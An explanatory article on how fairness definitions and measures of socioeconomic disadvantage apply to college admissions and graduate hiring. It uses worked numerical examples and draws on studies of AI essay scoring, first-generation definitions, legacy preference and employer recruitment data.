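# Algorithmic fairness and socioeconomic disadvantage in college admissions and graduate hiring

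## What is a selection pipeline, and when is it fair?

A selection pipeline is a series of stages in which each stage chooses only from the people who passed the one before. College admissions and graduate hiring together form such a pipeline. A college picks from those who apply, some of its graduates then apply for jobs, and an employer picks from those, usually over several rounds. Selective colleges and graduate employers both have more applicants than places, and both choose based on records that applicants have spent years building.

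Algorithmic fairness is a field, mostly within computer science, that studies what it means for a selection rule to be fair and how to check whether a given rule is fair. Its standard examples concern race and sex. Its methods are harder to apply to socioeconomic disadvantage, which means having fewer resources than others because of family income, parents' education or occupation, school or neighbourhood.

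### From application to job offer

Dana, an invented student, is a first-generation applicant by the usual definition because neither of her parents completed a college degree. At 17 she applies to several American colleges. Nearly all of them ask for her transcript, the record of her courses and grades, and the more selective ones ask for much more. *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey by the College Board, the organisation behind the SAT, to which 345 four-year colleges responded. Of those that admit fewer than 40% of applicants, 95% require or recommend essays and 88% letters of recommendation. Across the whole sample, 88% use holistic review for at least some applicants, meaning that readers weigh grades and scores together with essays, activities and circumstances. Some 38% use a formula for at least some applicants,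 and a formula is an algorithm even if an admissions officer could work it out on paper.

The College Board found that few colleges used AI to judge applications in the 2024–25 admissions cycle. 5% used it to sort and process applications, 3% to analyse written materials and 1% to score them. A further 19% were considering it for analysis and 16% for scoring.

Virginia Tech began using a language model to score essays one cycle later. The university had a record 57,622 first-year applications for fall 2025 and about 7,000 places. Two people used to score each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third stepped in if their scores differed by more than four points. Now one person and one language model score it, and a second person steps in if their scores differ by more than two points (Virginia Tech, 2025). Staff still make every admissions decision, but only one person reads the essay when the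 two scores are within two points.

Juan Espinoza, who runs enrollment there, praised the model's consistency in an interview with Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*. A consistent model avoids the problem of tired readers, but it could still consistently mark down, say, the prose of students whose schools taught little writing. The other uses Gecker describes vary a lot in how close they come to judging the applicant. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill generates "data points" about essays and transcripts for its human evaluators. Caltech has a chatbot interview applicants on video about the research projects they submit, and faculty review the recordings. Stony Brook is testing summaries of essays and letters that would highlight facts such as a parent's death or the care of younger siblings, which could help someone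 in Dana's position.

It is unclear how widely such tools have spread since then. In September 2026 the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to find out. The committee's letter mentions reports that some colleges use AI for final decisions, or are considering it. Gooch and Haviland (2026, *The Algorithm at the Gate*) surveyed staff who handle admission to master's and doctoral programmes about their expectations of AI. Of the 125 who answered these questions in February 2025, 73% agreed that AI would make candidates easier to evaluate within two to four years, and 71% disagreed that it would make admissions fairer. The respondents were self-selected, and their answers may be out of date.

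A college admits Dana, and four years later she has a degree and grades. Grading turns nobody away at the time, but recruiters later look at the grades, so grading is part of the pipeline. Surveys of admissions offices and recruiters do not cover grading software. Dana then applies for graduate jobs, where software plays a larger part.

Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, divide the employer's part of hiring into sourcing, screening, selection and evaluation. In sourcing, employers gather candidates, and programs may extract information from CVs and score it against the job description. Employers can also use these programs in screening, along with questionnaires, games that compare a candidate's play with that of current employees, and recorded video interviews from which models infer personality traits using facial expression, wording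 and tone of voice. In selection, people interview the remaining candidates, and software can estimate how likely each is to accept a given salary. Evaluation happens after hiring, but it affects later applicants because data on who stayed and who did well are used in the tools that screen them.

Graduate employers use a narrower range of tools than this, and the best stage-by-stage figures are British. They come from *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025), based on the annual survey by the Institute of Student Employers (ISE). ISE separates automation, where a system applies preset rules, from AI, where it learns from data. Among the employers surveyed, 57% fully automate numerical reasoning tests, 53% situational judgement tests (which ask what a candidate would do in a workplace dilemma) and 49% verbal reasoning tests. AI alone handles 15% of game-based assessments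 and 8% of other psychometric tests. In-person interviews, group tasks and role play remain 94–100% human. So Dana may well fail a test that no person marked, but if she passes, people will probably assess her at the later stages. This may change, since 62% of employers expect to use AI in recruitment in future. Employers are also under pressure from the number of applications. In ISE's 2026 report, 155 employers had more than 1.7 million applications for 31,577 jobs and work placements, or about 54 for each.

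Estimates of how many employers use AI in recruitment vary so widely that headline figures deserve suspicion. Mujtaba and Mahapatra (2024), in *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment*, cite a figure that 88% of organisations worldwide used some form of it in 2019. Yet Ulster University found in 2025 that only 4% of graduate employers in Northern Ireland had adopted it, and Trinity College Dublin reports a 2026 survey in which 60% of 269 employers in Ireland did not use it. Place and firm size probably explain part of the difference. Much of the rest must come from what people count as AI, since the term can cover both a chatbot that books interviews and a model that rejects candidates.

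### Three definitions and 200 applicants

Whether a person, a formula or a language model does the choosing, someone can ask whether the outcome is fair. Finocchiaro, Maio and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness*, sort the formal answers into two families. Individual fairness requires similar outcomes for similar people. Group fairness compares how whole groups get on. Statistical parity is the simplest group condition, and it holds when each group has the same selection rate:

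P(selected | disadvantaged) = P(selected | better-off)

P means probability, and the upright bar reads "given that the applicant is". Equal opportunity makes the same comparison among qualified people only:

P(selected | qualified, disadvantaged) = P(selected | qualified, better-off)

A group-blind rule is a way of choosing. It applies one cutoff to everyone and ignores group membership, so that two applicants with the same score have the same chance:

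P(selected | score, disadvantaged) = P(selected | score, better-off)

All of these sound fair, and it is natural to want them together. Suppose that 200 people apply to a college with 60 places. Of the 100 from better-off families, 40 are qualified, and of the 100 who are disadvantaged, 20 are. Suppose also, generously, that a test identifies the qualified applicants without error. Here are three ways to fill the places.

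| Rule | Better-off admitted | Disadvantaged admitted | Selection rates | Share of the qualified admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff | 40, all qualified | 20, all qualified | 40% and 20% | 100% and 100% |
| Equal numbers | 30, all qualified | 30, of whom 20 qualified | 30% and 30% | 75% and 100% |
| Equal numbers and equal odds | 30, all qualified | 30, of whom 15 qualified | 30% and 30% | 75% and 75% |

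The single cutoff is group-blind and satisfies equal opportunity, but better-off applicants get in at twice the rate. Equal numbers gives statistical parity but not equal opportunity, because ten qualified better-off applicants lose their places while every qualified disadvantaged applicant keeps one. The last rule satisfies both statistical parity and equal opportunity, but it is strange. To give qualified applicants in both groups the same chance, the college turns away five qualified disadvantaged applicants and admits five unqualified ones from the same group. The rule is also not group-blind, since an unqualified applicant has some chance if disadvantaged and none if better-off.

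A more sophisticated group-blind rule would not avoid this conflict. Under any such rule, every qualified applicant has the same chance of a place, q, and every unqualified applicant has the same chance, r. The better-off group's selection rate is then 0.4q + 0.6r and the disadvantaged group's is 0.2q + 0.8r, a gap of 0.2 × (q − r). The gap is zero only when q equals r, meaning that being qualified makes no difference to the chance of admission, as in a lottery among all 200 applicants. The 0.2 is the difference between the groups' shares of qualified applicants, so the conflict would disappear if those shares were equal.

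Finocchiaro and colleagues also cite work showing that parity constraints can leave every group worse off. The last row of the table looks like an example, with fewer qualified people admitted from both groups than under the single cutoff. Whether it is one depends on how admission affects the 15 unqualified disadvantaged students who get in. Parity has hurt the people it was meant to help if they struggle and leave with debts, but it has helped them if they catch up, in which case "unqualified" was perhaps the wrong word. Finocchiaro and colleagues criticize most formal definitions for treating selection as equally valuable to everybody.

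Institutions also choose what "qualified" means. A college could define it as likely to graduate or as likely to get high grades. Mujtaba and Mahapatra describe how a firm that defines a good hire as someone who will stay a long time may mark women down if women in its past records left sooner. Whether a selection process satisfies equal opportunity depends on the definition the institution chose.

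### Why class is different from race and sex

Under the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, a protected group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Mujtaba and Mahapatra illustrate the rule with a firm that hires 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 black applicants (30%), a ratio of one half. The college's single cutoff produces the same ratio, so it would raise legal concerns if an American employer had used it and the groups were white and black candidates.

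The rule does not apply to differences between rich and poor candidates. The federal employment laws that they list cover race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, age (40 and over), disability and genetic information, but not class. Research has largely followed the law. Finocchiaro and colleagues observe that the groups in group fairness are often legally protected classes. Fabris and colleagues also leave class out of their list of sensitive attributes, though it appears later under "elitism", their term for recruiters' preference for prestigious universities and for extracurricular achievements associated with family status.

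Legal habit is only part of the reason. Class is also hard to fit into these definitions because it comes in degrees and can change. Statistical parity needs two groups, so somebody has to draw a line through family incomes, and the size of the gap will depend on where the line falls. If one of Dana's parents loses a job when she is 16, her family's income changes that year, but the effects of the previous fifteen years remain.

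Socioeconomic disadvantage often goes unrecorded. According to Gecker, Georgia Tech is testing a tool to find low-income students who qualify for Pell Grants, the federal aid for poorer undergraduates, and may not have realised it. If the students do not know they qualify, an auditor who has only a record of admissions decisions is unlikely to be able to identify them. Researchers therefore use a proxy, a variable such as postcode or parental education that stands in for the missing one, which makes measuring disadvantage a separate problem.

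The most basic difference between class and race is that class partly consists of the resources that build qualifications. Researchers can test for racial discrimination with an audit study, in which employers receive applications that are identical except for one signal, such as a name. Fabris and colleagues cite well-known experiments of this kind, in which black applicants heard back less often than otherwise identical white ones. In an audit study of class, much of what researchers would hold fixed is part of class itself, such as the applicant's school, tutoring, and ability to spend a summer on an unpaid internship instead of a paid job. Race also works through schools and money, so the difference is one of degree. Still, a researcher who holds all of Dana's qualifications fixed has already removed much of the effect of her parents' income.

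### Unequal treatment and unequal preparation

Someone who looks at the single cutoff and calls it unfair could be making either of two complaints, and they call for different evidence.

One complaint is unequal treatment, where equally qualified people do not get the same chance. The single cutoff avoids this by admitting every qualified applicant from both groups, but that result depends on the test being perfect. Suppose the college's score rewards polished essays, so that five qualified disadvantaged applicants fall below the line and five unqualified but well-coached better-off applicants rise above it. The rule still ignores applicants' backgrounds, but it now admits 100% of qualified better-off applicants and 75% of qualified disadvantaged ones, so it fails to provide equal opportunity.

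The other complaint is unequal preparation, meaning that applicants did not have an equal chance to become qualified. It concerns the 40 and the 20, which were set before the college read any applications, so comparing equally qualified applicants cannot detect it. Finocchiaro and colleagues criticize individual fairness for this reason. Qualifications can be harder for disadvantaged people to obtain, so one of two applicants whom an algorithm treats as similar may have worked much harder to get similar qualifications. Even if a college treats equally qualified applicants equally, differences in childhood can still lead to differences in who gets a degree.

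Institutions tend to respond to complaints about unequal treatment but refer complaints about unequal preparation to an earlier stage. Employers point to colleges, and colleges point to schools. This is partly fair, since an employer did not choose anyone's primary school. But unequal treatment at one stage can look like unequal preparation at the next. If a selective college wrongly rejects Dana because her essay lacked polish, the college has treated her unequally. Four years later, a recruiter compares her CV, which lists a less prestigious university, with the CV of someone the college admitted. The recruiter may judge both CVs fairly on their contents, but the college's mistake now looks like a difference in preparation.

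## How is socioeconomic disadvantage measured?

To know whether a college or employer treats disadvantaged applicants unequally, one must first identify them. Family income is the obvious measure, but most people who select applicants have no reliable figure for it. They use fee waivers, whether a parent has a degree, a parent's job or a postcode instead. These measures agree less than one might expect, so an applicant can count as disadvantaged on one but not on another.

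### Family income, fee waivers and free meals

*Measuring disadvantage* (Jerrim, 2021) compares the measures that British universities and employers use with families' long-run income. Long-run income is a better measure of disadvantage than a single year's income, which might be from the year a parent lost a job. But Jerrim explains that selectors can seldom verify either figure, so they use proxies instead.

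One such proxy for American applicants comes from the Common App, a form that more than 1,000 colleges accept. Students state whether they are eligible for an application fee waiver, and the Common App's researchers treat eligibility as a sign of low income. *First-generation status in context, part two* (Kim, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024) reports that 33% of applicants were eligible in the 2022 season. The measure misses families just above the limit and students who do not realise they qualify.

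English state schools record eligibility for free school meals, which also depends on low income. A pupil counts only if a parent makes a claim, as the National Foundation for Educational Research points out in *Investigating the changing landscape of pupil disadvantage*. The Education Policy Institute's *Who has been registered for free school meals and pupil premium* found that the number of children in poverty differs significantly from the number who receive the meals. Researchers usually count anyone eligible in the past six years, but Rodrigues notes in *Finding the right measure of disadvantage for our 16–19 evaluations* that this measure stops at about age 16, with no agreed replacement. The Education Policy Institute's *Annual Report 2025* carries the earlier status forward, so a student whose family qualified briefly when he was 12 counts as disadvantaged at 18, while one whose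 family becomes poor at 17 does not.

Employers have to ask candidates directly whether they were eligible for free school meals, and the answers may not match school records. According to the Government Statistical Service's *Development of the socio-economic background harmonised standard* (2023), British government statisticians testing the question considered asking whether people had "received" free meals instead of whether they had been "eligible". They kept "eligible" because a significant share of respondents knew they had been eligible but had never received the meals. A candidate whose parents never claimed the meals can therefore truthfully report having been eligible, even though the school's record shows otherwise.

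### First-generation status

Since 1998, US federal law has defined a first-generation student as one with no parent who completed a bachelor's degree. If the student regularly lived with and got support from only one parent, only that parent's education counts. The Common App asks students for each parent's level of education, then the institution, degree and year. Its staff work out first-generation status from these answers instead of asking students whether they fit the definition.

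Because those answers are so detailed, Kim and colleagues could apply eight definitions to the same 1,188,251 domestic applicants from 2022.

| An applicant is first-generation if... | Applicants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| no parent attended college | 304,338 | 26% |
| no parent has an associate (two-year) degree or higher | 377,354 | 32% |
| no parent has a bachelor's degree (the federal definition) | 442,932 | 37% |
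| no living parent has one | 445,402 | 37% |
| no caregiver in the household has one | 459,828 | 39% |
| no caregiver in the household has one from a US college | 519,659 | 44% |
| no caregiver has one from a US college that predates the applicant's birth | 606,001 | 51% |
| at most one parent has a bachelor's degree | 709,850 | 60% |

A college could more than double its count of first-generation applicants by changing how it defines the term. The definition also affects the gap in exam results between these applicants and others. Under the federal definition, first-generation applicants reported an average of 0.27 passing scores on Advanced Placement exams, which test college-level work in high school, compared with 0.88 for other applicants. That gap of 0.61 widens to 0.73 under the broadest definition and shrinks to 0.41 under a definition that ignores parents' foreign degrees, presumably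 because many children of foreign graduates do well at school and are then counted as first-generation.

The best definition of first-generation status depends on its purpose. Kim and colleagues suggest that a programme to help with application deadlines could define it by whether any current caregiver attended an American college, since that person could help with the forms. For a programme that teaches career networking, it might matter more whether a parent had a degree before the student was born. Foreign degrees are the hardest case, because the degree alone does not show whether a parent who trained as an engineer abroad now works as one or drives a taxi. The University of California generally excludes students whose parents have a four-year degree, but its Riverside campus counts them as first-generation if the degree is foreign, according to The Press Democrat's *Who is a first-generation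 college student?*. *First-generation status in context, part one* (Kim, Armstrong and colleagues, 2023) found that 8.8% of applicants had a parent with a foreign bachelor's degree, so the rule for foreign degrees affects many people.

First-generation status is also a weak indicator of income. About 60% of applicants who were first-generation under the federal definition were eligible for a fee waiver, as were about 15% of other applicants. That works out to roughly three in ten eligible applicants who were not first-generation.

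### Parental occupation at 14

The Social Mobility Commission's official guidance, *Simplifying how employers measure socio-economic background* (2020), advises British employers to ask, above all, what job the main earner in the candidate's household did when the candidate was about 14. The employer then sorts the answer into one of three groups. The professional group includes teachers, nurses, solicitors, musicians and managers of every rank up to chief executive. The intermediate group includes secretaries, call-centre agents and small business owners, and the lower group includes plumbers, train drivers, cleaners and the long-term unemployed.

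The commission considers this the most accurate measure available to employers. It also usually gets the highest response rate and works for people who grew up abroad. It is less accurate when the earner was self-employed. An earlier version also asked whether the earner was self-employed, how many people worked there and whether the earner supervised anyone. The commission dropped these questions to make the measure easier to use, and estimated that doing so would put 12–15% of people in the wrong group. For example, the owner of a plumbing firm with two employees should count as intermediate, and a plumber who works alone under contract as lower. To reduce the error, the commission added "small business owners" as an answer, but it never field-tested how much this helped.

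The benchmark used to judge the results can also change. In May 2021 the commission recalculated its national benchmark from more detailed occupation codes, and its estimate of the working-class share of the workforce fell from 42% to 39%. An employer with 40% of its staff from working-class homes moved from below the benchmark to above it with no change in its staff.

The groups are also broad, so a nurse's child and a chief executive's child are in the same one. The question covers only one age, so it does not capture Dana's parent losing a job two years later.

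Employers have tended to prefer questions that are easier to ask. Among organisations in the 2020 Social Mobility Employer Index, a ranking that employers enter voluntarily, 58% asked staff whether they were the first generation in their family to attend university and 56% asked about their school, but only 37% asked about parental occupation.

### Neighbourhoods and schools

An area measure requires only the applicant's address. The best-known American example is the Area Deprivation Index, which researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison maintain. It combines census data on factors such as income, education, employment and housing to rank neighbourhoods by disadvantage, within a state or nationally. *Algorithmic Fairness amid Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2025) lists several others with different purposes, including one that a federal health agency built to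 plan for disasters and epidemics. Colleges have encountered area data mostly through Landscape, a College Board tool that described applicants' schools and neighbourhoods to admissions readers.

The income level of a ZIP code (an American postal area) is an imperfect guide to an applicant's own income, because rich and poor people live near each other. In Kim and colleagues' data, 40–49% of first-generation applicants and 16–24% of the others lived in ZIP codes with below-median income, depending on the definition. Suppose a college has 1,000 applicants, 200 of them poor, and flags everyone from such areas. If 45% of the poor applicants and 20% of the better-off ones live there, the college will flag 90 poor applicants and 160 better-off ones.

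| | Poor | Better-off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 160 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 110 | 640 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The flag misses 110 of the 200 poor applicants. It also includes 160 better-off applicants, so if the college gives flagged applicants extra credit, nearly two-thirds of those who benefit are not poor. Flagging only the very poorest areas would include fewer better-off applicants but miss more poor ones. If 20% of the poor applicants and 4% of the better-off lived in those areas, the college would flag 40 poor and 32 better-off applicants and miss the other 160 poor applicants.

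Area measures also hide unequal treatment from an auditor. Suppose the college admits 20% of better-off applicants and 10% of poor ones, wherever they live. An auditor who has only addresses will find that it admitted 41 of the 250 flagged applicants (16.4%) and 139 of the other 750 (18.5%), a gap of about two percentage points when the true gap is ten.

POLAR, a British measure, grades areas by how many of their young people go on to higher education. The Sutton Trust, the social mobility charity that published Jerrim's report, used the research behind it to warn that POLAR is only weakly correlated with household income. The measure tends to miss disadvantaged students who live in cities, rent their homes, have young mothers or are black. The charity advised universities not to use POLAR to judge individual applicants.

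Area measures can reasonably be defended because they record disadvantages that family measures miss. Tang and colleagues argue that neighbours of different backgrounds can face the same pollution and the same shortage of good schools. Some of the 160 better-off applicants may therefore have had worse schooling than their parents' income suggests. This is a good argument for recording the area as well as the family's circumstances, but a weaker one for using the area as a proxy for them. Tang and colleagues' own model of college admissions has only two regions, one rich and one poor, and everyone within a region draws academic preparation from the same distribution. In the model, poor applicants in the rich region are thus as well prepared, on average, as their wealthy neighbours.

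School type can also misclassify people. British employers often treat anyone who went to a fee-paying school as advantaged and anyone who went to a state school as disadvantaged. In 2020 the Social Mobility Commission added a separate answer for pupils at fee-paying schools whose bursary covered at least 90% of the fees. It made no similar change for well-off pupils at state schools, because identifying them would take further information, such as family income, which employers lack.

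### The UC Davis scale

The medical school of the University of California, Davis, combines several of these measures in a single score. Henderson, Jerant and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationships among Self-Designated Disadvantage, Socioeconomic Disadvantage, and Academic Performance*, set out how it works. The school takes eight items from the national medical school application:

- whether the applicant got a fee waiver
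- whether they spent their childhood in an underserved area
- whether the family received public assistance
- family income, in four bands that stop at $75,000
- whether the applicant contributed to the family's income
- whether they had a need-based scholarship
- how much of their college costs the family paid
- the parents' highest level of education

Applicants report all of these measures themselves except the waiver. Henderson and colleagues then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to test whether the eight measures vary together closely enough to reflect one underlying quantity. They did, and each applicant's score is a weighted combination of the eight, from 0 to 100, where higher means more disadvantaged.

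For research purposes, the team counts a score of 20 or more as disadvantaged. It chose that cutoff by checking which scores best predicted applicants' answers to a separate yes-or-no question about whether they consider themselves disadvantaged. Among 1,262 students who entered five University of California medical schools from 2011 to 2013, 222 were disadvantaged by both measures and 923 by neither. Another 64 had high scores but did not call themselves disadvantaged, and 53 called themselves disadvantaged despite low scores. About 70% of the 53 were from racial and ethnic groups that are underrepresented in medicine, compared with 9% of the 64. The 53 also did worse than the 923 on the first medical licensing exam, by 7.5 points on a scale that runs to 300, even after adjustment for earlier grades, test scores and demographic characteristics. The 222 and the 64 showed no clear gap after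 the same adjustment. A group of 53 is small, but their own description of themselves seems to reflect something that the eight items left out.

The scale became prominent after the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions in 2023. Admissions officers from dozens of universities asked the school about its methods, according to UC Davis Health's *Medical school awarded grant to share best practices on socially accountable admissions* (2024). In June 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026) accused the school of discriminating against white and Asian applicants and called the scale a proxy for race. The letter cites Henderson, who runs admissions at the school, describing the approach as "class-based affirmative action", and his slide on 14,919 applicants. All eight indicators were more common among applicants from underrepresented groups: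 22% of them had a fee waiver, compared with 9% of other applicants. But underrepresented groups made up only about 22% of the pool, so for each indicator, most of the applicants who met it came from other groups. UC Davis Health's *UC Davis statement on US Department of Justice findings* (2026) rejects the finding and describes the process as individualized and merit-based.

Almost any accurate measure of poverty in California would show a similar pattern, so the percentages do not settle the dispute. Much depends on why the school adopted the scale. The department also alleges that the school used race directly.

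### Yes-or-no flags and missing wealth

Turning a scale into a yes-or-no flag discards the differences among students on the same side of the cutoff. Henderson and colleagues found that moving the cutoff made little difference to how well the scale matched applicants' own answers, because most scores were below 15 or above 50. Yet the 222 students identified by both measures had a typical score of 92, while the 64 identified only by the scale had a typical score of about 50, and a flag puts both groups in the same category. First-generation status has the same problem, since it excludes both a student whose two parents have doctorates and a student whose single parent has a bachelor's degree. A college that reports only the share of its students with a flag can meet a target by admitting people who are just over the cutoff.

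None of these measures records wealth, which is what a family owns rather than what it earns. On the UC Davis income item, a family with an income of $80,000 and no savings scores the same as one with that income, $800,000 in savings and a second home. Savings can pay for a tutor or an unpaid internship and keep a household steady when a parent loses a job, so two families with the same income may prepare a child for selection very differently. Occupational measures also miss wealth. The Social Mobility Commission accepted that its "long-term unemployed" category could include extremely rich people, but still placed it in the lower group because it did not want employers to overlook the effects of long spells without work. Wealth may be part of what set Henderson's 53 students apart, but the application data can't be used to check this.

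### Missing answers

People often leave these questions blank for reasons connected with disadvantage. Nearly 12% of Common App applicants in 2022 had only limited information about at least one parent, and someone who has never met their father may not know whether he has a degree. The Social Mobility Commission warns that stigma may stop people from disclosing free school meals. The Press Democrat reports that a little over one in five California community college students did not report their parents' education in 2021–22, compared with one in ten at the California State University and about 3% at the more selective University of California. The community colleges probably also have the highest share of first-generation students.

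Suppose 30% of the poor and 10% of the better-off among the same 1,000 applicants decline to answer. A recruiter who drops the blanks will count 140 poor applicants out of 860, or 16% instead of 20%. One who counts blanks as "better-off" will get 14%. The UC Davis scale uses the second method, coding every missing answer as the most advantaged option. This stops applicants from raising their score by skipping a question, but it also gives an applicant who doesn't know their parents' education the same score on that item as a graduate's child.

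Many employers struggle to collect data on candidates' backgrounds to begin with. Tyler (2025), in *What is holding back social mobility in early careers?*, reports that 54% of the graduate employers in ISE's 2024 survey were dissatisfied with how many candidates disclosed diversity information, and 29% could not access or track it at all. These figures cover diversity data in general, and data on class may well be scarcer than data on sex or ethnicity because fewer employers are used to asking about it. Only 10% had a target for recruiting graduates from lower socioeconomic backgrounds. Tyler recommends collecting the information from unsuccessful applicants as well as successful ones, as did the employers whose recruitment records she studied with colleagues at University College London. An employer that surveys only its own staff may learn that few of them grew up poor, but it will not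 know whether it rejected such people or they never applied.

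## How does family advantage enter admissions decisions?

Colleges rarely know how much an applicant's parents earn. *Diversifying Society's Leaders* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2026) links anonymized tax records to test scores and to the internal admissions records of several selective colleges. The linked records show at which point rich applicants pull ahead of others with the same scores, and how both groups fared afterwards. The study concentrates on twelve private "Ivy-Plus" colleges, which are the eight in the Ivy League plus Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago. Fewer than 1 in 200 Americans attend one, but about a quarter of US senators did, as did three-quarters of the Supreme Court justices appointed in the past half-century.

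### Applicants with the same test score

The 2023 working paper behind the article covers 5.1 million people who took the SAT or ACT, the two main admissions tests, in 2011, 2013 or 2015. Chetty and colleagues averaged each family's income over the years when the child was 12 to 17, so a single bad year like the one Dana's family had counts for less. They compare the top 1% of families, with incomes above $611,000, with families with incomes of $91,000 to $114,000. They call the second group middle class because its incomes are near the middle for applicants to highly selective colleges, although well above the middle for the country.

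Among students who scored 1510 out of 1600 on the SAT (the 99th percentile), more than 30% of those from families in the top 1% by income went to an Ivy-Plus college, compared with 10% of those from the middle class. Across all scores, weighted to match those of the students these colleges enrol, students from the top 1% were 2.3 times as likely to attend as middle-class students with the same scores. Students from the poorest 40% of families were slightly more likely to attend than middle-class students with the same scores, so the gap at equal scores is mostly between the very rich and everyone else. Poor students are scarce at these colleges largely because few of them have such high scores.

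A typical Ivy-Plus class has 1,650 students, of whom 261 come from families in the top 1%. If their children attended at the same rate as middle-class students with the same scores, there would be 93, or 168 fewer.

### Where the extra students come from

At equal scores, children from the top 1% were 37% more likely to apply than middle-class children. Among applicants, they were 58% more likely to get in, and among those admitted, they were 15% more likely to enrol. Most of this last gap arises because rich students more often apply in the early round, and students admitted early are more likely to accept.

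Chetty and colleagues count recruited athletes separately, because colleges usually invite athletes to apply only when they are likely to get in and have committed to enroll. The 168 divide as follows.

| Source | Extra students from the top 1% | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for children of alumni | 52 | 31% |
| Higher non-academic ratings | 35 | 21% |
| Athletic recruitment | 27 | 16% |
| More applications | 34 | 20% |
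| More acceptances of offers | 20 | 12% |
| Total | 168 | 100% |

The first three rows are the colleges' own decisions, and together they account for 114 of the 168 students in the gap, or about two-thirds. That share depends partly on the order of the calculation, because the rates of application, admission and enrolment multiply. Of the 261 students from the top 1%, 220 are not recruited athletes. Equalising their admission rate first removes 40% of them and leaves 133. Equalising enrolment then removes 15% and leaves 113, and equalising application removes 30% and leaves 79. Equalising application first would remove 66 students instead of 34, leaving fewer for admission to remove. Averaged over the possible orders, the colleges' decisions account for 96 of the 168, or 58%. Two-thirds is therefore at the high end, but the colleges' decisions are the largest part of the gap on either calculation.

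At the five highly selective public universities with admissions records usable for this comparison, applicants with equal scores had almost the same chance of admission regardless of their parents' income. Rich students are still overrepresented at such universities, mainly because they apply more often, especially from other states. At MIT, unlike at other Ivy-Plus colleges, attendance also hardly varies with income among students with equal scores.

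### Children of alumni

A legacy applicant is one whose parent has an undergraduate degree from the college. Dana cannot be a legacy anywhere because neither of her parents has a degree, and neither can any other first-generation applicant under the federal definition. Legacies made up 2.5% of all applicants to the Ivy-Plus colleges with records, but more than 9% of applicants from the top 1%. The preference also helped richer applicants more. Legacies from the top 1% were five times as likely to get in as the average applicant with similar scores, while those from families below the 90th percentile were three times as likely.

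Legacy preference seems to explain most of the advantage that children of Ivy-Plus graduates have at their parent's college. Chetty and colleagues used legacies' ratings, grades, school and background to predict how they would have fared without the preference, and found that they would have got in only slightly more often than other applicants. Admissions readers also see things missing from the data, such as the wording of a letter, so the researchers looked at how the same legacies did at other Ivy-Plus colleges, where any hidden strengths should also have helped them. Legacies were about four times as likely as similar applicants to get into their parent's college, but only slightly more likely to get into the others. The other colleges might have rejected them because they expected them to choose the parent's college, but the result was similar at higher-ranked colleges, which have less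 reason to worry about this.

Legacy preference has become much less common, but the decline has been smaller at the most selective colleges. *Legacy Preferences Have Declined but Persist at Highly Selective Colleges* (Alonso, 2026) describes a September 2026 report by Class Action, an advocacy group that criticises elitism in higher education. About half of more than 1,700 four-year colleges considered legacy status in 2015, and 23% did in 2024, the latest year with data. Of the 89 colleges that admit a quarter of applicants or fewer, 57% considered it in 2024. Public colleges rarely consider it, and in half the states no public college does. These figures do not show how much legacy status helps an applicant at each college.

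Private colleges may keep the preference partly for financial reasons. The economics blog Conversable Economist points out that they depend on donations and so have an incentive to favour alumni and the very rich. Chetty and colleagues do not measure donations, so their results do not show how much money a college would lose by ending the preference.

### Ratings, activities and essays

Readers at most highly selective private colleges give each applicant separate academic and non-academic ratings. Chetty and colleagues examined these ratings most closely at the one college where they were most detailed, leaving out legacies and athletes. Among applicants with the same test scores, those at every income level were about equally likely to have a high academic rating, but those from the top 0.1% were 1.4 times as likely as those from the bottom 99% to have a high non-academic rating. The non-academic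 rating reflects activities, leadership and letters from teachers and school counsellors.

Much of this difference is linked to the high schools applicants attend. Applicants from non-religious private schools were twice as likely to get into an Ivy-Plus college as applicants from affluent public schools with the same scores and demographic characteristics. When high schools were ranked by how often their students got in, given their scores, about 61% of applicants had high academic ratings at both ends of the ranking, but the share with high non-academic ratings rose from 15% at the bottom to nearly 40% at the top. Stronger teaching is therefore unlikely to explain the advantage, since it should have raised academic ratings as well. These figures do not establish that private schools cause the difference, because families choose schools and may choose a private one for a child who already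 rows or plays the cello.

In *Inequality Beyond Standardized Tests*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied the activities that applicants reported on the Common App. Better-off applicants listed more activities, leadership roles and awards. A student who works after school or looks after siblings has less time for leadership roles, and may not think the job or the caregiving is worth listing.

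Essays also carry information about income. *AI and Holistic Review* (Alvero, Arthurs and colleagues, 2019) analysed 283,676 essays by 93,136 applicants to a selective public university system. Each essay was labelled by whether the applicant's reported household income was above or below the median (about $43,000), and three kinds of model were trained to predict the label from the text alone. Random guessing would be right half the time. The best model scored 74% on F1, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A simple model that only counted words did nearly as well as a neural network, so applicants' word choice carries much of the signal.

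All the applicants in this study identified as Latinx, so differences between ethnic groups cannot explain the result, but the figure may not hold for other applicants. Because the dividing line was $43,000, the models were mostly separating poor families from those with modest or middling incomes, far below the top 1%. In a 2021 paper in *Science Advances*, Alvero, Giebel and colleagues extended the work to 60,000 applications and found that the content and style of essays were strongly related to both household income and SAT scores. A college that puts less weight on tests and more on essays may therefore be replacing one measure related to income with another.

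A model's ability to detect income in an essay does not prove that human readers favor richer applicants. Readers might even use the same clues to credit poor applicants for what they have overcome. The risk of favoring richer applicants is greater where software scores essays, as at Virginia Tech, because a model trained on past scores could learn to reward their vocabulary even if no one intended it. Alvero and colleagues therefore advise against judging applicants by computer alone, but they also propose using such models to check whether scores from colleges' human readers correlate with applicants' income.

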